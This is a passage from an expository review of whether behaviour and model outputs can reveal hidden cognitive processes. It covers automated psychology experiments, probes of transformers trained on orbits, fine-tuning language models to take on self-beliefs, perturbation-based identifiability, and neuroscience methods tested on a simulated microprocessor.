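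A successful prediction that nobody had thought to check can partly substitute for a known answer. A new experiment would be a stronger test, because the search selected the programs for how well they fitted part of the same data. Kasenberg and colleagues also warn that their programs are not guaranteed to match the brain's mechanisms.

### Agents that choose the experiments

All these methods work with whatever data they are given. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (June 2026) describe a system whose AI agents also design experiments and recruit participants online. They tested it on the classic psychological question of why some sequences of coin tosses seem more random than others. Most people find HTTHHHTH more random than HTHTHTHT, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

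The system starts with four theories adapted from the literature. In each round, one agent suggests between 100 and 300 pairs of sequences to show people. A formula then selects the pairs whose answers should best distinguish the theories. The expected information gain from a pair c is

EIG(c) = H(M) − Σ P(r | c) H(M | r, c),

where H(M) is the present uncertainty about which theory is right, measured in bits, and H(M | r, c) is the uncertainty that would remain after response r. The sum runs over the possible responses.

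Suppose there are two theories, both equally likely to be right, so the uncertainty is 1 bit.

| Theory 1: chance of choosing the left sequence | Theory 2: chance of choosing the left sequence | Expected gain from one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 60% | 0.09 bits |
| 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |

A pair on which the theories agree is useless, however accurately both predict the answer.

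After collecting the answers, the system enters an inner loop. One agent looks for patterns in the data that the best theory doesn't reproduce, and another writes new theories to account for them.

To test recovery, Prystawski and colleagues removed one of the four starting theories and used it to generate the answers. In every case, the system found a theory whose predictions were closer to the truth than those of the best remaining starting theory. All four theories came from published work, so the missing one might have been in the training data of the language model behind the agents. The researchers therefore repeated the test with four "alien" theories that no psychologist would propose for people, such as one in which a sequence seems more random the more heads it contains. The system recovered these even more accurately, perhaps because they were simpler. Without the inner loop, recovery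 was notably worse.

The researchers judged success by comparing predicted choices over all pairs of sequences of up to eight tosses. They did not require the discovered theory to use the same steps as the planted one to reach its answers. Of the four kinds of recovery, this is recovery of the function computed, not of the algorithm.

In the experiments on people, the researchers ran the system three times, each with three rounds of 40 participants. Every run found a theory that fitted better than the starting ones, and the best theory accounted for 83 per cent of the variation that any theory could explain. But the runs produced different accounts of the mental process. In two of them, the winning theories were that people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness. In the third, the winning theory was that people infer whether a fair coin produced the sequence, and distrust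 sequences with too even a balance of heads and tails.

The predictions of the winning theories typically differed by no more than about 9 percentage points. If one theory predicts 55 per cent and another 46, an answer gives only about 0.006 bits of information about which is right, nearly fifty times less than in the last row of the table. Researchers could look for pairs on which the theories differ more. Until they do, the three runs are a practical example of several processes that fit almost equally well.

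### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets from geometric patterns. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them. They simulated solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

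To find out what the network had learned, they devised an inductive-bias probe, which examines how a network generalises when it learns something new from a small amount of data. In a simpler example from their paper, a walker starts at the first of five positions in a row and can move left, move right or stay put. The network receives only the moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave the walker in the second position, so a network that has learned to represent positions should treat these two records alike.

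The probe has three steps:

1. Label each position 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train the network further on a few records with the labels of their final positions.
3. See which labels it gives to other records.

The researchers repeated this with many random labellings. They measured how consistently the network gave the same label to records that ended in the same position, and how well it distinguished records that ended in different ones. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect, although the moves it predicted as most likely were always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A network's design therefore affects how it generalises, even among networks that all predict legal moves.

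In the solar systems, the hidden state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. After further training on simple functions of this state, the transformer did not generalise based on the state. It often made similar predictions for orbits whose states were very different, and its predictions often differed between orbits with similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

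F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then used a program to search for a formula that described the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A model that received the true state as its input led to Newton's law every time.

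The comparison with that model is a little unfair, because it was told the masses and the transformer was not. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path round a much heavier sun, so its acceleration is much easier to work out from a record of positions than the force on it. The missing masses might therefore explain some of the transformer's errors, but not why several of the formulas leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

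The researchers' experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks may instead learn which moves are legal next. A network trained to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often produced a wrong board that still allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. Networks also tended to generalise in the same way across different boards that allowed the same moves.

This result seems to conflict with the belief-state experiments, in which small transformers kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token, but both can be true because a network can store a distinction without relying on it to learn something new. The probe measures only whether the network relies on the distinction, so a poor score doesn't show that the state is absent. It does show that a network can predict a process's outputs almost perfectly without generalising by their causes.

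### Planting a belief

A study from October 2026 had a more encouraging result with a psychological cause. In the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy, a core belief about oneself shapes many kinds of thought and behaviour. Someone who believes they are incapable might blame themselves for a late bus, give up easily, and remember mainly their failures.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied six core beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. For each belief, they had GPT-4o write roughly 343 brief reactions to everyday events, as someone who held that belief. They then trained ten language models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on the reactions for one belief at a time.

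They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. The main results came from five kinds of question that the training had not covered: statements about oneself, rules for living, ways of coping, what a person notices or remembers, and how they explain events. Before training, the models chose a given belief's reply 16.7 per cent of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief's reply more often, by 14 to 24 percentage points depending on the model.

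The researchers checked several simpler explanations.

| Simpler explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any further training has this effect | Train on neutral reactions to the same events | In three models, belief training always raised the trained belief more than neutral training did |
| The test repeats the training text | Separate the questions by how closely the right reply resembled the training text | In one model, the least similar third still shifted by 15 points, against 39 for the most similar third |
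| Some reactions almost state the belief | Train only on the half from which the belief was harder to infer | The total shift was smaller, but it spread to other kinds of question in about the same proportion |
| The model becomes gloomier or more cheerful in general | Count only replies with the same positive or negative tone as the trained belief | The trained belief accounted for 46 to 52 per cent of them, where chance would give 33 per cent |

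The last check had one exception. Training on the belief of being unlovable increased the choice of "worthless" replies more than of "unlovable" ones. The clinicians also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

The training also changed how models behaved on other tasks. Models trained on "incapable" reactions could answer as many factual questions as models trained on "capable" ones. But when "I don't know" was an option, they chose it about three to six times as often on questions that both kinds of model could answer.

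### Recovered or already known?

Wu and his team knew which belief lay behind each set of reactions, but their results may not show that the models recovered it from the reactions alone. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of text, which presumably included many examples of people who felt incapable and many descriptions of how such people behave. They may only have used the reactions to pick which familiar kind of person to imitate.

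Several results favour this explanation. A keyword search found content about coping, memory or the causes of events in only 0.3 to 3.6 per cent of the reactions, so the links between a belief and its other effects must have come largely from earlier training. Simply describing the belief in a prompt also shifted the untrained answers in all ten models, by between 7 and 21 points with the most effective prompt. It reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

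Choosing among known kinds of person takes much less evidence than discovering them. If a model has already learned six kinds, and each reaction is 1.5 times as likely to come from the right kind as from any other, ten reactions multiply the odds in its favour by about 58. A few hundred reactions are plenty for choosing among known kinds, but could hardly teach a model from scratch how a belief affects memory and coping. A clearer test of recovery would use an invented belief with effects unlike those of any human belief, and check whether a model could infer those effects from examples.

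The links learned in earlier training might come from the way people's beliefs shape what they write, in which case text prediction has recovered something about human psychology. They might also come from books about therapy, or from common ideas about what insecure people are like. Wu and colleagues gave 515 adults a shorter version of the questionnaire in Chinese. People who chose one negative belief on one kind of question were barely more likely to choose it again on another kind than to choose a different negative belief. The three negative beliefs were therefore less distinct in these people than in the trained models. Few of the participants were depressed, so patients might show a clearer pattern.

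The models also departed from Beck's theory in ways that bear on the process behind their replies. The shift was about the same size for every kind of question, and when the researchers varied which kind they trained on, they found no direction in which the effect spread. A belief also had no more influence in situations that concerned it, such as an exam for someone who feels incapable, than in other situations. The models had learned which replies tend to go together, but the study gives much less reason to think that they produce those replies in the order Beck's theory describes.

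### What separates the successes from the failures

Some of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as success. Avitan and Golan required the method to identify the source, whereas AUTO-PSYCH only had to find a theory whose answers were close to the source's. By the second standard, many of the failures among the vision networks would have been successes, because the wrong network won by predicting the source's judgments better than the refitted source did.

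The range of candidates also matters, because a candidate that can change more to fit the data can imitate more sources. A recurrent network with one or two variables has between 40 and 80 adjustable numbers, while the vision networks had 250,000 each even when the researchers made their tables equal. A narrow range, however, can leave out the truth, as the learning rule without a memory did. Researchers can check for this with a larger network, much as they can use Oh and Gobet's networks to see how much a theory has missed. Ji-An and colleagues found that larger networks predicted most of their animal data no better than small ones, so the small ones probably missed nothing that affects behaviour in those tasks, though they might still have the wrong process.

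Better experiments can help when the candidates make different predictions. Avitan and Golan collected judgments on random sets of three images, and they recommend choosing images on which the networks disagree. AUTO-PSYCH did this with coin tosses and needed only a few rounds. But no choice of images would separate the two networks that describe a mouse by its size and furriness if the researcher is allowed to rescale those features afterwards. The researcher would have to limit the fitting first and have some reason to believe the limit is right for people.

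Prior knowledge can provide such limits. Vafa and colleagues point out that in 2023, other researchers recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits using a network with his laws of motion built in. Those laws describe how a force changes a body's movement, so the network only had to find the force. A transformer without them had to work out both the laws and the force from positions.

Psychologists have no equally well-tested laws of thought to build in. They can assume that people learn values, hold beliefs or use few variables, but a recovery test will usually succeed if the planted process meets the same assumption. A test is more informative when the planted process violates it. The rule with a memory exposed a blind spot this way, and the tests with alien theories showed that AUTO-PSYCH could find theories that the literature would not suggest. But all four alien theories were simple,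 and the process behind a human judgment may be both complex and unfamiliar.

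## Whether other kinds of data would close the gap

Overwriting a single letter could distinguish the counter from the reverser, which a million undisturbed trials could not do. Researchers therefore disagree about whether all outputs carry too little information about the mind, or only those collected without interfering. If the problem is passive collection, experimenters can fix it by intervening and still record only behaviour. Otherwise they will have to measure something else, such as eye movements or brain activity.

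### Functions that leave few traces

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that some mental functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from it. Some are private, such as noticing that a plan isn't working. An insight may happen only once and leave little trace online, and much social reasoning takes place in private conversations. They also list switching strategies, learning over a lifetime, thinking up new explanations, common sense and emotional intelligence.

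They think AI models lack these functions because the training data barely show them, and they think this lack explains why models can do very hard tasks but fail at easier ones. In one test, they asked three leading models from late 2025 to write a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable by checkmate in one move. The models could write the code for a working board but often supplied impossible positions. In interactive sessions, one system kept repeating its failed approach, although it had imported a chess library that could have checked the positions.

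Mineault and colleagues warned that newer models might not make this mistake, so the mistake is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Their claim that models struggle to come up with new explanations is more outdated, because models have since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, which takes new ideas as well as deduction.

Their evidence about long tasks is more recent. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working hours, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. This length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Claude Mythos, in data from July 2026. In November METR reported up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. But Mineault and colleagues found that the curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer had hardly changed shape between GPT-4 and Mythos. The table gives the success rates that their fitted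 curves imply.

| | Task completed half the time | Task twice as long | Task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure per hour | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Models from GPT-4 to Mythos | 50% | 33% | 4% |
| People | 50% | 41% | 20% |

If workers catch and correct their own mistakes, their success rate should decline slowly as tasks get longer, and Mineault and colleagues suspect that models lack some of this ability. Part of the gap could also arise because the human curve pools people of different skill. The best workers may account for most of the successes on long tasks, even if each person has a constant risk of failure. Pooling fast and slow learners flattened the average practice curve in the same way.

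### Three ways to add information

Mineault and colleagues use X for brain activity, Y for the ordinary output that developers train on, such as text, and Z for any other behaviour that X influences but developers rarely use. Many versions of X could produce the same Y, so the researchers propose three ways to narrow them down.

The first needs no new kind of measurement. Psychologists would fit a cognitive model to people's behaviour, then use its latent variables to train an AI model. The cognitive model supplies an inductive bias about X, and Mineault and colleagues accept that this helps only if the candidate models include human-like ones. As evidence, they cite Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described problem solving as a search through a tree of possibilities, an idea AI researchers later applied successfully to language models. This example shows that a theory of human thought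 can help a machine, but not that latent variables fitted to people's choices are the ones people have.

The second proposal is to collect more process data, which are measurements taken during a task, such as eye movements, mouse movements and spoken thoughts. Suppose a reverser looks at the last letter before 90 per cent of keypresses, and a counter does so out of habit before 30 per cent. Each look multiplies the odds in favour of a reverser by 3, and each trial without a look divides them by 7. If looks on different trials are independent, nine looks in ten trials favour a reverser by about 2,800 to 1, while the letters typed favour neither. But this calculation requires knowing beforehand how often each kind of person looks at the last letter. If both looked equally often, the eye movements would not help to tell them apart.

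The evidence that such data improve AI models is less direct than it sounds. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which rewarding correct intermediate steps improved a model's mathematics, but those steps came from the model, not from people thinking aloud. They also cite gains from training on people's judgments of which of three images is the odd one out. Those judgments are outputs, and Avitan and Golan could not reliably identify a known network from millions of such judgments. Spoken thoughts are closer to the mental process, but they are also outputs, so a learner has to assume that people report their steps accurately.

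The third proposal is to record brain activity and behaviour together, so that researchers measure X instead of inferring it. In the cited studies, training on brain recordings improved audio and video models on tests of meaning and social understanding, and made image models harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures. These improvements don't establish that a model has adopted a human process, because the recordings might only make it rely less on fragile details.

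Existing recordings also mostly cover the wrong abilities. Mineault and colleagues found that most of the tasks in 21 data sets from intensive scanning of people involved vision or language, which models already handle well. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of recordings on tasks that rely on functions that models lack before deciding whether to collect far more. They leave open whether training on such data would give models those functions.

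### Changing the input on purpose

Experimenters can also learn more from behaviour alone by controlling what people respond to. Dimming one letter to slow one part of a task is an example. Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, generalises the idea, borrowing from engineers who study an unknown machine by feeding it chosen inputs. At time t a person is in a hidden state x_t, the experimenter applies a perturbation u_t, and the person produces behaviour y_t:

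x_(t+1) ~ Q(· | x_t, u_t) and y_t ~ R(· | x_t).

Q gives the probabilities of the next state, and R gives the probabilities of the behaviour. The researcher fits a model to one set of perturbations, then checks whether the model responds as the person does to perturbations not used in the fitting.

Suppose a person's stress at each step is a times the previous level plus b times the pressure they are under. Under a constant pressure of 1, stress settles at b/(1 − a). This is 2 for someone with a = 0.5 and b = 1, and also for someone with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. If we ignore random fluctuations, we could not tell these two people apart from any amount of data collected in this steady state. But if we removed the pressure, after one step the first person's stress would fall to 1 and the second's to 1.6.

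| Steps after the pressure stops | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.4 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

Cipresso ran a simulation of this kind on a simple linear system with known parameters. A model fitted to varied perturbations was at a distance of 0.35 from the true system's behaviour on new perturbations, compared with 1.62 for a model fitted to nearly constant ones. The simulation had no human participants, so it illustrates the principle but doesn't show how well it works on human behaviour.

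To judge a set of perturbations Π in advance, Cipresso proposes the measure

Δ(Π) = inf over θ₁ ≠ θ₂ of [sup over u in Π of D(P_θ₁(· | u), P_θ₂(· | u))],

where D is the difference between the behaviour that two candidate models predict. For each pair of models, one finds the perturbation that separates them best, and Δ is the lower limit of these separations over all pairs. Cipresso counts the set as informative if Δ is above zero. For models with continuously adjustable parameters, this is too strict. People with a = 0.5 and a = 0.5001 respond almost identically to everything, and one can always choose a closer pair, so Δ is zero even when enough data could distinguish any two people. It is sufficient for every pair to differ under at least one perturbation.

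Cipresso recommends virtual reality, where a program can repeat a situation exactly or choose the next perturbation based on the person's responses, much as AUTO-PSYCH chose its coin-toss sequences. But Anderson's translations work whatever the inputs are, and Cipresso asks only that a model behave like the person within a stated range of situations. Well-chosen inputs can therefore reveal much more of the function a person computes without showing how the person represents anything.

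### Estimating how fast people forget

Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, tested the same model of learning on designed and passive data. In this October 2026 study, a pupil's mastery k of a topic lies between 0 and 1 and changes at the rate

dk/dt = g(1 − k) − Λk,

where Λ is the forgetting rate and g is the effect of practice. Practising the topic at intensity p contributes A(1 − e^(−αp)) to g, so each extra repetition adds less than the one before. Practising one topic can also raise mastery of another.

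For two topics, they proved that a suitable schedule determines every parameter. The proof shows how to calculate them:

1. Let the pupil rest. Mastery then decays at the rate Λ. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in seven days, Λ is (ln 2)/7, or about 0.1 per day.
2. Have the pupil practise only the first topic, at two intensities. Since Λ is known, the changes in mastery give g at each intensity. If the second intensity is double the first, the ratio of the two effects is 1 + e^(−αp). A ratio of 1.5 therefore means that αp is ln 2, which gives α and then A.
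3. Use the second topic's mastery during the same period to work out how much practice on the first topic carries over.
4. Repeat the last two steps with the topics swapped.

On simulated data without noise, this method recovered the parameters to within about one part in 10¹⁵. The researchers then fitted the model to records of 25,000 pupils on Junyi, an online learning site, covering 39 topics. The estimated forgetting rates correlated at 0.83 with topic difficulty. The researchers' checks showed that the model had not measured forgetting, although by the field's usual standards this correlation would count as evidence that it had.

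| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of each pupil's answers | The correlation with difficulty was 0.83, against 0.85 for the same run unshuffled |
| Use an older model's estimate of how often pupils slip | It had a correlation of 0.80 with difficulty |
| Give every topic the same forgetting rate | Predictions were just as accurate |
| Simulate pupils who forget every topic equally fast, on the real schedule | The fitted rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty |

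Under steady practice, mastery settles at g/(g + Λ), where Λ is the forgetting rate. If g is 0.3, a forgetting rate of 0.1 gives a mastery of 75 per cent and a rate of 0.3 gives 50 per cent. The fitted forgetting rate can therefore be high for a topic that pupils often get wrong, even if they don't forget it quickly. The measure of difficulty was the error rate in the same records, so some correlation between difficulty and the fitted forgetting rate was almost bound to appear.

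Forgetting did show in the data, with accuracy falling from 75 per cent after gaps of less than an hour to 59 per cent after gaps of more than 30 days. But only 2.4 per cent of the answers came after a gap of a day or more, so these answers had little influence on the fit. Human text may have a similar weakness. It includes many informative changes in people's circumstances, but a model scored on every token may gain little from them if they make up a small share of the text.

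The two kinds of data differ less than the simulated success suggests, because the theorem assumes that the observer can see mastery itself, which is not an output. Errors of only 0.01 in the observed mastery put the parameters off by 18 per cent, and errors of 0.05 put them off by a factor of 34.

Kostanian and Beklaryan also simulated pupils who followed a designed schedule but gave only right or wrong answers. They recovered nothing about forgetting with the settings they had planned, so they chose others that made forgetting easier to detect. After they allowed for difficulty, the estimated forgetting rates correlated with the true ones at 0.40, and at 0.03 when they shuffled the answers. Rest and varied practice therefore made some recovery possible, but it was far from the exact recovery in the theorem.

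### Recording every transistor

If designed inputs are not enough, the obvious next step is to look inside the system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this approach on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip as if it were a brain.

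An engineer would explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two numbers, for example) and stores the result. The neuroscience methods found things other than this cycle.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, and 186 that only one game needed | No transistor is specific to a game; they carry out simple operations such as addition |
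| Relating each transistor's activity to the screen | A few transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | None of those examined was directly involved in setting the brightness |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real connections, such as registers affecting the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the influence of the accumulator on the registers |
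| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | The chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

A "Donkey Kong transistor" could arise if Donkey Kong were the only game that had to carry a digit when adding numbers during start-up. Disabling the circuit that carries digits would then stop only Donkey Kong, although the circuit has nothing to do with the game's content.

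Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods might not produce a real understanding of the brain however much data researchers collected. They admitted that brains differ from chips in many ways, but most of the differences they listed should make the chip easier to analyse. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had already made a similar point with a thought experiment. In it, a neuropsychologist examines computers damaged by hammer blows and discovers that the video card is necessary for the display, but doesn't learn how the computer works.

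The wiring diagram did let engineers simulate the chip accurately enough to run its games. In terms of the four kinds of recovery, they had the physical mechanism and could predict behaviour from it, but the analyses failed to find the algorithm. Jonas and Kording thought that experiments isolating one computation would have helped, and so would better theories. For example, someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

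Several replies accept the diagnosis and propose better tests. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends trying the methods on artificial networks, which resemble brains more than a chip does and which researchers can still observe and alter completely. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues that the field first needs a formal definition of success and proposes one based on interventions.

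If two units can each do the same job, disabling either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who disables one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. To address this, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, disabled the units and connections of a small network that played an arcade game, singly and in combination. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses the Shapley value, which averages what a part adds across every possible combination of the others. The two interchangeable units would each receive half the credit. The Shapley value is a better measure of a part's contribution, but it does not show what the part computes.

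*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* argues that behavioural work provides understanding and that interventions on the brain test causes. An experimenter who had seen a chip add numbers would at least know to look for an adder inside it.

Training AI models on brain recordings would avoid part of this difficulty, since a network could learn from recordings that no scientist can interpret. But the network might learn the wrong parts of them. A network trained to predict the activity of the chip's transistors could do fairly well by learning the rhythm of the clock, which accounts for much of the activity but reveals little about the computation.

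### Networks trained to make mistakes

Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting Up for Failure*, used brain recordings to check what a network had learned from behaviour. They studied a memory task in which a person or monkey sees two coloured items, waits, and then reports the colour of whichever item a cue indicates. Sometimes the person or monkey reports the other item's colour, which psychologists call a swap error.

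Researchers usually train networks to do such tasks as well as possible. Radmard and colleagues instead trained theirs to produce a realistic pattern of answers, including swaps. Training that minimises squared error would have pushed the network towards answering with a colour between the two, so they adapted a method used in image generators to let the network learn to give either answer. Networks need more examples than experiments provide, so the researchers generated the training answers with a statistical model they had adjusted by hand to produce typical human errors.

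They compared the networks with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques. If each neuron's firing rate is treated as a coordinate, the average activity for each colour is a point, and these points form a ring. Before the cue, the ring for the upper item and the ring for the lower item lay in perpendicular planes. During the cue, the planes turned until nearly parallel and stayed that way until the monkey answered.

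Networks trained with swaps in 5 to 10 per cent of answers, close to the monkeys' rate, showed the same sharp and lasting change. Networks trained for the best performance did not show it in full, and neither did networks trained by the new method on answers without swaps, so the full change depended on the swaps. In a version of the task where the network had to find an item by its location, the pattern appeared only if swaps were more common between items close together.

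This is some of the best evidence that outputs can reveal more than the function computed, since the networks learned only from behaviour yet matched a feature of brain activity that was not in their training data. Errors help because fewer processes produce the right mistakes in the right circumstances than produce correct answers. But the researchers also chose a design with brain-like neurons, which may partly explain the match. They compared a few features of brain activity in one task, so the networks and the monkeys might still reach their answers differently.

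The networks also led to the prediction that swaps should be more common on trials when the two planes are closer to parallel before the cue. Recordings from monkeys could test this.
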